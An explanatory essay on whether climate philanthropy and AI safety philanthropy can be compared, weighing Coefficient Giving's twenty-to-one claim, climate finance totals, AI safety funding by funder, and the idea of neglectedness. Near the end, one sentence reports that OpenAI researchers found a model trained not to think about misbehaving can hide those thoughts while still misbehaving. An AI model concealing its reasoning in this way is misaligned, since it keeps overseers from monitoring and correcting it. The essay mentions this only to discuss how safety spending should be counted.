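# How the role of philanthropy differs in climate and in AI safety, and whether their giving can be compared

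## How climate work and AI safety are paid for

Philanthropic giving is money that foundations and individuals give without expecting a financial return. Banks, households, companies and governments provide nearly all the money for climate projects such as solar farms, electric cars and railways, and gifts amount to less than one per cent of what they spend. In AI safety, which consists of research, policy work and training meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, philanthropy has long been the main source of money outside the AI companies. Despite this difference, some funders compare the two giving totals and treat the gap as a sign that AI safety is short of money.

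### The twenty-to-one claim

The disputed comparison comes from *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, an article that Coefficient Giving, the largest donor organisation in AI safety, published in October 2025 under its former name, Open Philanthropy. Coefficient mostly spends the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who together set up the foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient's staff estimated that donors gave roughly $9–15 billion to climate mitigation (cutting greenhouse gas emissions) in 2023, about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024.

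Coefficient did not state the AI safety total, but dividing $9 billion and $15 billion by 20 gives a range of $450 million to $750 million.

That range is hard to reconcile with what donors have since disclosed. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organisation's 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) at $168 million. For both the range and this figure to be right, another $280–580 million must have come from other donors, or from Coefficient grants under other headings such as AI policy. The other donors with published 2024 figures gave far less than that in total. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list kept by an online grants platform, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $41 million that year and the Long-Term Future Fund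 gave $5–6 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed less than half of the $60 million it directed in 2025. Together with Coefficient's $168 million, these amounts come to at most about $245 million.

Climate giving in 2023 was about 37 to 61 times the $245 million recorded for AI safety in 2024, rather than the claimed 20 times. The true AI safety total was surely higher, because the records leave out Coefficient's policy grants and several smaller funders. Still, they suggest that if the claimed multiple is wrong, it is too low. Comparing giving in the same year also raises the multiple. Climate giving grew in 2024, and if AI safety giving that year was what the claim implies, climate giving was about 25 times as large.

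Coefficient Giving offered four reasons for new donors to enter the field, and the ratio supports only the fourth. The first is that Good Ventures turns down some promising grants, for example to certain conservative policy groups, so other donors have to make them. The second is that policy organisations do better with several backers, ideally ones who fit their politics or their country. The third is that when one donor dominates a field, that donor's blind spots affect the whole field. Coefficient admitted that it had been slow to expand its own technical safety grants. The fourth, and the only one that involves climate, is that the field gets too little money for the size of the risk. All four reasons underlie Coefficient's estimate that it can usually point outside donors to grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones, the grants that its next dollar would fund.

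### Climate gifts and climate finance

The climate figure in the ratio matches estimates from ClimateWorks, a San Francisco foundation that has published estimates of climate giving since 2020. *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024) estimates that donors gave $9.3–15.8 billion for mitigation in 2023. The latest edition, *Funding trends 2026* (ClimateWorks, 2026), puts the 2024 figure at $11.7–18.4 billion, about 2.1% of all charitable giving worldwide.

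The range is wide because nobody records what individuals give. Foundation giving is easier to measure. Esmaeili and colleagues collected grant data from more than 90 foundations, added public sources such as tax filings, and estimated that foundations gave $4.8 billion in 2023. For individuals, they relied on market-sizing research by two outside firms and estimated $5–11 billion. The firms' midpoint was $10.5 billion, near the top of that range, and it excluded the very largest gifts. More than half of the climate total is therefore an estimate of what individuals gave. Menon and Dooley (2026) report in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* that foundations gave $6 billion in 2024, which leaves roughly $6–12 billion for individuals.

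This affects the ratio because the known AI safety totals come almost entirely from foundations and organised funds. If Coefficient's estimate was also based on such giving, it is fairer to compare its $450–750 million with the $4.8 billion from climate foundations, and the multiple drops to between 6 and 11. With the lower AI safety figure of $245 million, the multiple is again about 20. Neither comparison includes gifts for adaptation, which means coping with the effects of climate change. In a first survey of more than 40 large foundations, ClimateWorks found at least $600 million in adaptation gifts in 2023.

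Climate finance is public and private investment in cutting emissions or adapting to climate change. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research and advisory group, adds it up every year. In *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues (2026) counted $2,008 billion for 2024, the first year above $2 trillion, and estimated about $2,060 billion for 2025.

Private money made up about 62% of climate finance. Banks and other commercial lenders supplied $572 billion, households $333 billion and companies $327 billion. Among public sources, state-owned banks and enterprises supplied $329 billion, development banks $280 billion and governments $140 billion from their own budgets. Households spent $111 billion on battery-electric cars alone, at least six times as much as all donors gave for mitigation.

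Dividing the gifts by the finance gives the share:

- low end: $11.7 billion ÷ $2,008 billion = 0.58%
- high end: $18.4 billion ÷ $2,008 billion = 0.92%

Johannes Ackva, who manages the climate fund at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, quotes a smaller share. Founders Pledge's *Meeting the Moment* (2025) reprints his remark to the press that climate philanthropy is about 1/200th of climate spending, or 0.5%. Dividing the bottom of the 2023 range for philanthropy ($9.3 billion) by the 2023 finance total ($1,891 billion) gives the same result. His figure and the 0.6–0.9% are really the same estimate, but they are a year apart and differ in which end of the range they use.

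The other common figure is harder to reconcile. Alliance magazine, which covers philanthropy, reported that 0.1% of climate finance comes from philanthropic funding, in an article that drew on giving data for 2021. That share of the year's climate finance would be about $1.3 billion, but ClimateWorks counts $3.4 billion from foundations alone. The magazine gave no derivation, but the figure may be low because it came from a database of capital investment, which would omit most of what donors pay for.

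Climate finance and climate giving are totaled under different accounting rules. Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025), the methodology behind the annual count of climate finance, restricts the count mainly to money that goes directly into projects and physical assets, such as a wind farm or the full price of an electric car. It excludes research and development because the price of installed equipment already includes that cost, and counting both would count the same money twice. ClimateWorks includes gifts for climate research in its total for climate giving, so a foundation's grant to a university laboratory adds to that total but not to climate finance.

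It is unclear how much advocacy the Climate Policy Initiative's figures cover. They include some spending on policy support and on building the capacity of institutions, and since 2025 the list of possible sources has had a category for philanthropies and advocacy groups. The amounts are small. In energy, industry and buildings, the heading that includes this kind of mitigation spending came to about $2 billion in 2024. The figures don't show philanthropic giving separately, but group it with institutional investors, investment funds and unidentified sources in a line marked "other", worth $24 billion. If that line included every climate gift, gifts would make up between half and three-quarters of it, which leaves implausibly little for the other sources.

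The two counts also differ in when they record money. Climate Policy Initiative records the whole sum when the parties close a deal, however long the money takes to arrive. ClimateWorks tries to record each year's payments, so a $50 million gift spread over ten years adds $5 million a year.

The total for gifts is not a subset of the total for climate finance, so 0.6–0.9% is a ratio between two separate measurements, not a share. It still holds up well as an order of magnitude, because adding every gift to the finance total changes the result by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Abraham and colleagues also have provisional estimates for power grids, metro lines and household adaptation. Including these would raise climate finance to about $2,250 billion and lower the ratio to 0.5–0.8%. On any of these definitions, gifts equal less than 1% of the money spent on climate change.

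### AI safety giving by funder

Manifund keeps the most detailed public count of giving to AI safety. Its edition of 1 November 2026 lists what each funder gave in 2025 and what Manifund expects each to give in 2026. The last column below shows how firm each 2026 figure is.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | 2026, expected ($m) | What the 2026 figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The funder's own plan for the year |
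| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate; no grant list published |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A plan to give "up to" this much across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | A plan; over $60m mobilised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of a first round; no results published |
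| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate; most awards not announced |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants to 1 November, projected to year end |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | A pledge of €50m over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donations to 1 November, projected to year end |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Manifund's estimate |
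| Sum | about 570 | about 1,850 | |

The rows add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, or $1.6 billion for 2026 without the OpenAI Foundation. That row could arguably be left out, because the foundation is a nonprofit whose wealth rises and falls with its large stake in OpenAI, and because its "AI resilience" programme covers defence against biological threats and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. The table excludes what governments and AI companies themselves spend on safety.

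Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 sum and 54% of the expected 2026 sum. Any error in its row matters more than all the small funders together, and that row depends on which grants are counted. Manifund reached $409 million for 2025 by adding two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient reports $351 million for that year, counting only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. On the same definition, it committed $168 million in 2024 and, as of September 2026, was on track to pass $1 billion for that year. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

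The table counts some dollars twice. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field and now makes small grants, has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gives some of its money through Manifund's platform. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 and handed over to the Transformative AI Fund. It is putting about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which several donors share a panel of evaluators. Manifund's staff think the overlap does not change the overall picture. That seems plausible for 2025, because Coefficient and the next two largest funders account for almost nine-tenths of the total.

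The greater risk with the 2026 figures is mistaking forecasts for grants. Two months before the end of the year, only a few rows in Manifund's table were based on awards that the funders had published. Longview's $200 million is a target from recruitment material that it has since taken down, and it now predicts only that the year will be "substantially bigger" than the last. The table lists $40 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, while Manifund's own grants database estimates $25 million. The total also leaves out some funders, including the Future of Life Institute, which gave $7 million in 2025.

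Multi-year grants also inflate the AI safety total relative to climate. Coefficient's figures are commitments, which recently included $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for the research laboratory Redwood Research. ClimateWorks would spread these sums over the years in which the money is paid out, so its method would give a 2026 figure for AI safety below $1.85 billion. There is too little public information to estimate how far below.

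Even with a generous discount to the figures, AI safety giving has grown fast. Climate giving grew much more slowly over the same period. Menon and Dooley report that foundation grants rose 30% in 2024, with early signs that funding held steady or rose in 2025. A ratio of climate to AI safety giving calculated for 2024 was therefore out of date within two years.

### From a total to a judgement about need

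To conclude from a giving total that a field needs more funders, Coefficient has to rely on a few ideas from economics and grant-making practice.

Neglectedness, or how few resources a problem receives, links funding totals to need because it is used as a sign of how much an extra dollar would achieve. A volunteer choosing between picking up litter on a beach with two hundred helpers and on one with two will usually do more good at the second. But neglectedness is only a sign, and the second beach may have few helpers because it is already clean.

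A volunteer deciding where to spend a morning needs to know its marginal value, which is the good done by the next unit of effort rather than by the average one. A student with one evening left before her exams faces the same problem. Even if history is her best subject, she should study chemistry if the extra evening would raise her chemistry grade but not her history grade. Likewise, a field can have done a lot of good per dollar so far and still be a poor place for the next dollar, or the reverse.

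Neglectedness is evidence about the value of additional funding only because of diminishing returns. Each further dollar tends to achieve less, since funders pick the best uses first. If two fields had equally good lists of projects and equally serious problems, the one with less money would have better projects left to fund. Both conditions are large assumptions. Fields also differ in how many good projects they contain and how fast returns fall, and money may not be the scarcest input. Coefficient Giving says that in AI safety and biosecurity, promising projects outnumber the people available to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its own impact.

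Coefficient's comparison also doesn't account for the kind of work a gift pays for. Direct funding pays for the work itself, as when a donor buys books for the town library. Influence funding is meant to change how governments, companies or investors spend or behave, as when a donor pays for a campaign to make the council keep the library open on Sundays. If that campaign succeeds, the council pays for the extra opening hours every year, but if it fails, the library gains nothing.

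Donors in both fields fund research and policy work. In climate, the Doerr family's $1 billion gift to Stanford University pays for research, while Founders Pledge gave $1 million to DEPLOY/US, which used it to coordinate eight right-of-centre groups defending a federal lending programme for clean energy. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving has paid for Redwood Research's experiments, students' doctorates, and policy research at think tanks such as RAND. The balance differs between the fields. Ackva tells climate donors to look for organisations that can steer the much larger sums society already spends, which makes sense when gifts are 1/200th of the total. AI safety donors have had no comparable two trillion dollars of safety spending to steer, and much of their money has gone to the researchers, courses and laboratories that make up the field.

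Suppose one donor gives $1 million to a group pressing a government to finance clean power, and another gives $1 million to a team testing whether AI models deceive their users. The first gift is small compared with the government spending it is meant to influence, while the second may be most of the team's budget. A ratio of giving totals counts both as $1 million. Better data alone will not settle the dispute over the ratio of 20, because the dispute is about whether gifts that do different jobs belong in one ratio.

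## The case for comparing gifts with gifts

A giving-to-giving comparison looks only at two fields' philanthropic totals. People who favour it can accept that gifts serve different purposes in climate and AI safety. Their case begins with the donor, who can redirect gifts but not a bank's loans or a ministry's budget, and so needs to know what other donors have not funded.

### Work that only donors will pay for

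Suppose governments and donors would both pay for some of a field's projects, such as new laboratories, but only donors would pay for others, such as a watchdog that criticises the government's record. The government could spend billions and build every laboratory while the watchdog still had no money. Returns on funding watchdogs diminish as donors give more, so the government's laboratory budget doesn't show how far those returns have fallen.

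Some work needs philanthropy because its other likely funders have a stake in the outcome. A ministry has little reason to fund its critics, and critics who take its money lose some credibility. A group that lobbies for stricter rules on AI companies would face the same problem if those companies funded it. One donor's money also cannot fully replace another's, because many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from any single source. A dollar from a new donor can therefore make room for about another dollar from Good Ventures.

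When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) added economic reasons why businesses and governments leave gaps for donors. The benefits of research and many kinds of advocacy spread so widely that hardly anyone can profit from paying for them. AI companies collect the rewards of faster progress almost at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne by other people, so competition pushes them to spend too little on safety. This underspending is a weaker reason to leave company money out of the count, since a company that spends too little on safety may still spend a lot.

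The boundary is also unclear in climate. Solar developers pay trade associations to lobby for solar power. Climate donors are most clearly needed where a policy would help the climate but no company would gain enough to campaign for it.

### Nuclear risk as a test case

Johannes Ackva of Founders Pledge defended this way of counting in an exchange about nuclear war with Vasco Grilo, who has estimated the risk that such a war would cause human extinction. Grilo had added up money from all sources and concluded that nuclear risk was far better funded than AI risk. Ackva replied that totals combining different kinds of money are a poor guide to how much philanthropy neglects a field. Governments spend heavily on nuclear risk, he said, but almost no money goes to civil society, meaning independent bodies such as charities and think tanks. He therefore expected additional gifts to be quite effective.

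Ackva argues that governments, companies and donors can each do things the others can't, so a dollar from one does not replace a dollar from another. Where state budgets are large, he expects many of the most valuable gifts to pay for challenging, advising or lobbying the government, work the government cannot fund for itself.

The figures under discussion came from an earlier edition of *Nuclear weapons*, a guide to the problem by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. That edition put philanthropic spending at $57–190 million in 2021. Its estimate of total spending on preventing nuclear war was a guess of $1–10 billion a year, after discounting money that did little to make war less likely. Gifts could therefore have been anywhere from 0.6% to 19% of the total. Ackva objected that the estimate of total spending was an unsourced guess. He added that a similarly broad count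 for AI could also run into billions, because it would include spending on the government offices that regulate technology.

The current edition gives more detail, and most of it supports Ackva's case. The US agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons has a budget of about $25 billion. Of that, $19.8 billion goes to modernising the weapons, which 80,000 Hours thinks has an unclear effect on risk, and about $2.5 billion goes to non-proliferation, emergency response and counterterrorism. 80,000 Hours guesses that governments worldwide spend $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, but it counts this as only $1 billion because so little of it is aimed at preventing a large nuclear war. Annual giving fell from around $50 million to around $35 million after the MacArthur Foundation, the field's biggest donor, decided in 2020 to leave. Three of the largest independent organisations in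 the field have about 70 staff between them.

Philanthropists can easily find work on nuclear risk that a government would be slow to fund. 80,000 Hours favours limits on the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon is unlikely to pay for a campaign to introduce them. Founders Pledge suggests funding studies that would question official thinking about what happens after the first nuclear weapon goes off. It also cites an earlier success, the philanthropic strategy that led to Cooperative Threat Reduction, a US government programme to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union.

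Ackva's argument needs the two kinds of money to stay almost completely separate. If governments spent 0.35% of that $10 billion on the sort of independent advice and criticism that donors support, they would match all $35 million in gifts. Governments fund some outside research on nuclear policy, so the share is above zero. His argument is therefore most convincing for lobbying and open criticism, and much less so for research, where a defence department and a foundation may well fund people in the same university.

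Showing that donors give little does not show that the next gift would achieve a lot. Ackva said that many obvious things were not being done. Grilo answered that there might be less obvious reasons why nobody had done them, and asked for evidence. Ackva replied that governments cannot fund some kinds of work. This explains why good projects might go unfunded, but it does not identify any.

MacArthur's exit can be read in the same two ways. Some observers took it as a sign that the foundation's nuclear grants had achieved too little. However, the outside evaluation MacArthur had commissioned criticised one strategy, to reduce reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and did not judge the wider field.

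Ackva claimed only that a large state budget does not make a field crowded for donors, and he seems to be right. He was not trying to put nuclear risk ahead of AI, and he said he was fairly convinced that Grilo's basic point would stand.

### What Coefficient Giving counts

Coefficient Giving uses three criteria to choose causes: importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), tractability (how far a donor could contribute to progress), and neglectedness. Its definition of neglectedness has varied, but most versions focus mainly on other philanthropists.

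In 2012, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was looking for causes with "a shortage of strong other philanthropic actors". It separately required a clear explanation of why neither governments nor businesses could bring about the change. Its 2018 *Cause Selection* preferred causes that received less attention from others, "particularly other major philanthropists". Alexander Berger, who runs the organisation, repeated that phrase in the Stanford Social Innovation Review after the name change. The post announcing the new name defined neglectedness more narrowly still, as the amount of philanthropic resources a cause already attracts.

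The current guide, Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, is broader, giving preference to causes that get less attention from donors, businesses and governments. Yet its main worked example, lead poisoning, counts only philanthropic money. Coefficient has no single rule on whose money matters, and its publications contain support for either comparison.

The 2012 version is probably the best of these for comparing gifts with gifts, because its first step, before counting donors, is to establish why nobody else will pay. Solar farms would fail that test because banks and companies already finance them, but a campaign that no company would profit from could pass. A donor therefore learns much more from counting gifts to the campaign than from counting gifts to solar farms.

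### What the claim about climate is for

Coefficient Giving uses the ratio of 20 to argue that AI safety has too little money for the scale of the risk, so more money for projects the organization already knows about would still do a lot of good. Its article is an appeal to people who could give at least $250,000 a year. Coefficient Giving does not say in it that climate work has too much money, or ask climate donors to switch.

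The statement is about both money and scale, but the ratio measures only money. Coefficient's guide accounts for both in a similar comparison. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research funding, or around 12 times as much per death. The claim about climate includes no measure of scale comparable to the death count. A donor who thinks AI is as dangerous as climate change will therefore see a twentyfold shortfall in AI safety funding, while one who thinks it is a twentieth as dangerous will consider the funding proportionate.

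### Equal gifts and unequal needs

Two fields that receive the same amount in gifts can have different needs, even if the risks they address are equally grave. Suppose two fields each receive $100 million in gifts. In the first, governments pay for everything except advocacy, and advocacy groups could make good use of $100 million. In the second, donors are the only funders, and the field could use $100 million for advocacy and $900 million for research. Comparing only gifts makes the fields look equal, although the first has all the gifts it can use and the second has a tenth of what it could use.

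The main objection to comparing gifts with gifts is that they pay for different work in the two fields. This difference does not clearly favour either side of the climate dispute. AI safety donors pay for research and training as well as advocacy, so a ratio of 20 may understate how short of money the field is. But climate advocates work on power stations, transport, farms and buildings in nearly every country, while a small number of companies and governments make most of the important decisions about advanced AI. Donors may give 20 times as much to climate partly because advocates have more to do there.

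Manifund counted about $570 million in AI safety giving in 2025, roughly 16 times the $35 million that 80,000 Hours reports for nuclear security. A donor who moved from climate to AI safety only because of the ratio between their giving totals would have almost as good a reason to move again, to nuclear security. Few AI safety donors would accept that. They would answer that AI is the greater risk, or that they know of better projects in AI safety, and neither answer is based on the giving totals.

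### When a first signal is enough

A defender of the comparison can reply that the ratio is only a first indication of where to give. That fits Coefficient Giving's description of its own methods. It treats all three of its criteria as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness, and says it can find good grants in crowded fields if the problem is important enough. When a cause looks promising, staff read background material and interview experts. If it still looks promising, they review the research in depth, draft a strategy and sometimes make a few trial grants. They decide whether the cause has enough good projects to justify a fund only after this work.

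The reply is good enough for a donor deciding what to look into. A misleading ratio would waste some staff time, but the later checks would probably catch the mistake.

The reply can also be stronger when the gap is very large and the problems are of similar size. Before Coefficient set up a fund for lead poisoning in 2024, donors spent about $10–15 million a year on the problem, while malaria and tuberculosis, which do comparable harm to health, attracted a hundred times more. Even if those diseases needed ten times as much from donors, a tenfold gap would remain. Coefficient also had evidence that the work could succeed. After a study in Bangladesh found high levels of lead in turmeric and the authorities acted, the lead in people's blood fell by roughly 30%. The fund paid out $42 million in its first year.

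A much smaller error could close the gap between climate and AI safety. If climate work needed ten times as much from donors as AI safety does, a ratio of 20 would shrink to 2. The ratio for foundation money alone, which was between 6 and 11, would shrink to between 0.6 and 1.1.

The reply fails when someone uses the ratio to show that the next dollar would do more good in AI safety than in climate, because showing that takes evidence about particular grants. Coefficient has such evidence for AI safety, and it is the stronger part of its appeal. But its estimate of 2–5 times compares AI safety grants only with other AI safety grants.

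## The case for comparing all spending

An all-spending comparison adds up everything spent on a field, whoever pays. If a bank seeking a profit has already financed a solar farm on the sunniest site, a donor who wants to build another must settle for a worse site. On this view, anyone who works on a problem makes it more crowded, whatever their motive or source of funding.

### Why 80,000 Hours lowered climate change

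In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change from its top group of problems to a second group that includes global health. *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* explains the move. Yearly climate finance had nearly doubled, from about $640 billion in 2019/20 to $1.265 trillion, more than 3,000 times the money going to reduce factory farming. The organisation argued that, because of diminishing returns, the 100,000th person to work on an issue will probably achieve less than the 100th, all else equal.

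Crowding was one reason 80,000 Hours did not keep climate change in its top group of problems. Another was that extreme warming had become less likely, and 80,000 Hours put the chance that climate change would directly cause human extinction below one in a million. It thought progress was easier on climate change than on AI safety, because people can tell whether a policy is working by whether emissions fall, but this advantage was too small to change the ranking. It still wanted more money to go to climate work, and did not ask people already in the field to leave.

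How much less the 100,000th person achieves depends on how fast returns diminish. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the value of an extra dollar into three parts:

good done per extra dollar ≈ (good from solving the whole problem) × (fraction solved by doubling the money) ÷ (money already going in)

80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources solves about the same fraction of the problem. Going from $1 trillion to $2 trillion would then achieve about as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. If two problems are equally large and solvable, the 100,000th person working on one would achieve about a thousandth of what the 100th person working on the other achieves.

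Problems are rarely equally solvable, though. According to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, the fraction of a problem that would be solved by doubling the resources spent on it varies by a factor of 100 to 1,000 among the problems people usually analyse. A gap that large could offset most or all of a thousandfold difference in spending.

### Newer figures

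80,000 Hours now places climate change last on its main list of problems. But it has concentrated on AI since April 2025, and it warns that its views on other problems are unlikely to stay current.

80,000 Hours now publishes widely differing figures for climate and AI spending. Its problem profile *Climate change* still puts climate spending at over $640 billion a year and spending on AI risk at $10–50 million, a ratio of between 13,000 and 64,000. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its newer career guide, puts climate finance at about $1.6 trillion, but a chart in the same chapter shows $100 billion for climate change and $1 billion for AI alignment and control, a ratio of 100.

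The profile's AI figure is too low, since the donors on Manifund's list gave about $570 million in 2025. Its climate figure is also out of date, as climate finance has since passed $2 trillion. If $1 billion is right for AI, updating both figures would give a climate-to-AI ratio of about 2,000. The remaining difference between $2 trillion and $100 billion for climate depends on how much of the money counts as work on the problem.

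The number of people working on AI risk has also grown. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives estimates of about 300 people in 2022, 1,100 in a 2025 analysis, and "a few thousand" now, while The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000–4,000. Someone who joins AI safety today is therefore closer to the 3,000th person than the 100th. Under the logarithmic rule, her advantage over the 100,000th person in climate work is about 33 times rather than 1,000.

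### Would governments already fund the best projects?

In an exchange about nuclear risk, Johannes Ackva objected to counting all spending together because donors can pay for work that governments cannot. Vasco Grilo replied that, for any problem, one can always find some set of projects that nobody funds. He started from the assumption that returns diminish as overall spending grows, because otherwise the government would fund the philanthropic projects itself.

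A household budget illustrates Grilo's reasoning. If a dollar of insulation saved more heat than a dollar of fuel provided, a sensible household would move money from fuel to insulation until the two were equally worthwhile. An outsider who then paid for insulation would do no more good than one who paid for fuel. But many homes are badly insulated. Some owners don't know what they would save, and some landlords don't care because the tenant pays the bill.

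A government could go wrong in the same ways. To fund the best projects, it would have to know they exist and roughly what they would achieve, which is hard for early research and harder for a campaign that may take ten years to succeed. It would also have to want the same results as the donor. A government that answers to today's voters may knowingly pass up a project whose benefits go mostly to foreigners or people not yet born. Emissions cuts have this problem because each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else.

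80,000 Hours relies on the same gap in values in its advice. It argues that someone who cares about a group many times more than the average person does can expect to have many times the impact, by her own values, if she helps that group. It also warns that neglectedness is a good sign only when others are ignoring a problem for bad reasons. Neither point would matter much if governments reliably funded whatever did the most good.

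A government that knows about a project and wants it may still be unable to pay for it, because officials often cannot move money between departments' budgets.

Grilo's assumption is most plausible for services like childhood vaccination, where the benefits are well known, voters want them and the state can simply buy the vaccines. 80,000 Hours cites mass immunisation as an example of excellent work that governments and large foundations already pursue so vigorously that a new donor may have little to add. The assumption is much less plausible for a campaign to change how a government regulates power companies.

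It also implies, awkwardly, that AI safety is not short of money, because governments that found and funded the best projects everywhere would have funded the best AI safety projects too. Grilo's argument therefore works only if governments choose well within a problem but badly between problems. This is possible, since a defence ministry can compare two ways of securing warheads, but it may be nobody's job to compare spending on warheads with spending on AI safety.

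A more modest version of his argument doesn't require governments to be so capable. When thousands of organisations have spent decades and trillions of dollars on a problem, somebody has probably tried most of the obvious ideas. A donor who thinks she has found an overlooked one should be a little more suspicious of it than she would be in a small, new field. For example, *Climate stabilization*, an essay by former emissions specialists, grants that earlier assessments of climate as well funded had merit, but argues that governments have almost entirely overlooked one category of response. Because so much has been spent on climate, it makes sense to ask why governments overlooked this category, and they may have had a good reason.

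### Discounting money that does little

People who favour comparing all spending can still discount some of it. 80,000 Hours did this in a climate profile focused on the most extreme risks of warming, which its *New report* (2016) introduced. Martin Hare Robertson's *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile* (2019), a draft replacement, quotes the earlier profile's estimate of $100–1,000 billion a year, which 80,000 Hours cut to an "effective" $10–100 billion. 80,000 Hours explained that much of the money would have gone to the same projects for other reasons, did not focus on extreme risks, or was badly allocated.

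The $1.6 trillion for climate is 1,600 times the $1 billion for AI safety. Discounting only the climate money tenfold lowers that ratio to 160, and under the logarithmic rule the next climate dollar then looks ten times as valuable as before. The $100 billion in the career guide's chart is equivalent to a sixteenfold discount on the $1.6 trillion.

Bad allocation is the most convincing of the three reasons for the discount. If a government wastes $10 billion on a scheme that barely cuts emissions, the good projects are still there for someone else to fund. The investor's motive is no reason to treat the field as less crowded, because a solar farm that an investor would have built anyway still cuts emissions and occupies the site. The lack of focus on extreme risks is a doubtful reason too, because the same profile said that ordinary emissions cuts disproportionately reduce the chance of extreme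 warming.

80,000 Hours later adopted a different rule. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* limits the count to resources that people commit with the intention of solving a problem, because measuring accidental help had proved impractical. By that standard, the climate finance total is too high, because it includes household spending on electric cars, and many of the buyers presumably weren't trying to address climate change. The organisation still used the whole total in its 2024 decision.

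Leaving out spending that helps by accident should make little difference if analysts adjust the rest of the calculation to match. Where companies have already done much of the work for profit, doubling the deliberate spending will solve a smaller fraction of what remains, so the solvability score should fall. But an analyst might leave out spending on electric cars and forget to lower that score.

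Safety spending by AI companies should be discounted for similar reasons. Most leading developers train their models on human ratings of their answers. This makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, so companies would pay for it even if they had no concern about catastrophe. 80,000 Hours lists it as a safety method but warns that it may stop working once people can no longer judge the answers. Other spending could do harm. OpenAI researchers found that training a model not to think about misbehaving can teach it to hide those thoughts while still misbehaving. A company could count such training as safety spending even though it made the model harder to monitor.

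Nobody has a reliable figure for how large the AI discount should be. If it were also tenfold and applied to the whole $1 billion, the ratio would rise back to 1,600. Discounting only company money would raise the ratio by less, because most donors' grants are already aimed at severe risks.

Counting all of one field's spending but only the most relevant part of the other's can produce almost any answer. 80,000 Hours reports that the world spent about $130 billion on preventing and controlling disease outbreaks in 2024, then cites an estimate that only $1–10 billion of this is relevant to the worst pandemics. Climate finance of $1.6 trillion is about 12 times the full amount but 160 to 1,600 times the relevant part. 80,000 Hours concludes much more cautiously that catastrophic pandemics are at least five times as neglected as climate change.

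### Spending compared with need

Hare Robertson had a more basic objection to the 2016 profile. He thought it was a mistake to judge neglect by budget size without asking how much the problem requires. Giving What We Can, which encourages giving to effective charities, uses a definition closer to his when it asks whether a problem is getting the response it deserves.

By that standard, climate change is badly underfunded. 80,000 Hours acknowledged in its 2024 decision that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, had called for three to six times current funding. The Climate Policy Initiative puts the need at $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, about three times what the world spends now. No comparable estimate exists for AI safety, where researchers disagree about whether the problem can be solved, so nobody can say which field is further from having enough.

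Hare Robertson gave the example of two problems that each have $50 of funding, one needing $100 in total and the other $200. He argued that they are not equally neglected, because the second is much further from a solution.

His example is correct about how much funding is still needed, but it doesn't support giving to the second problem. Suppose solving either problem would do the same amount of good, and a dollar makes the same amount of progress on each. If the next dollar solves 1% of the cheaper problem and only 0.5% of the more expensive one, the larger need makes the gift less effective. One commenter on his draft made this point under the heading "More expensive things are worse", and added that giving costly problems a higher neglectedness score removes the cost from a cost-effectiveness estimate.

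An unmet need of $4 trillion a year therefore shows that the work is unfinished, but an additional dollar could achieve a great deal or very little, depending on what it funds.

Hare Robertson had a better argument about solvability. Project Drawdown, a research group that catalogues climate solutions, had listed 80 measures that would cost $29.6 trillion and avoid 1,034 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2020 and 2050. The world would emit only slightly more than that over the period at 2018 rates. Doubling climate investment would raise an extra $13.9 trillion over those thirty years, enough to pay for almost half the list. He concluded that a doubling would solve 10–100% of the problem, while 80,000 Hours had assumed 1%. If Project Drawdown's cost estimates are right, this is a good reason to expect an extra dollar to achieve more, whereas the size of the funding gap is not.

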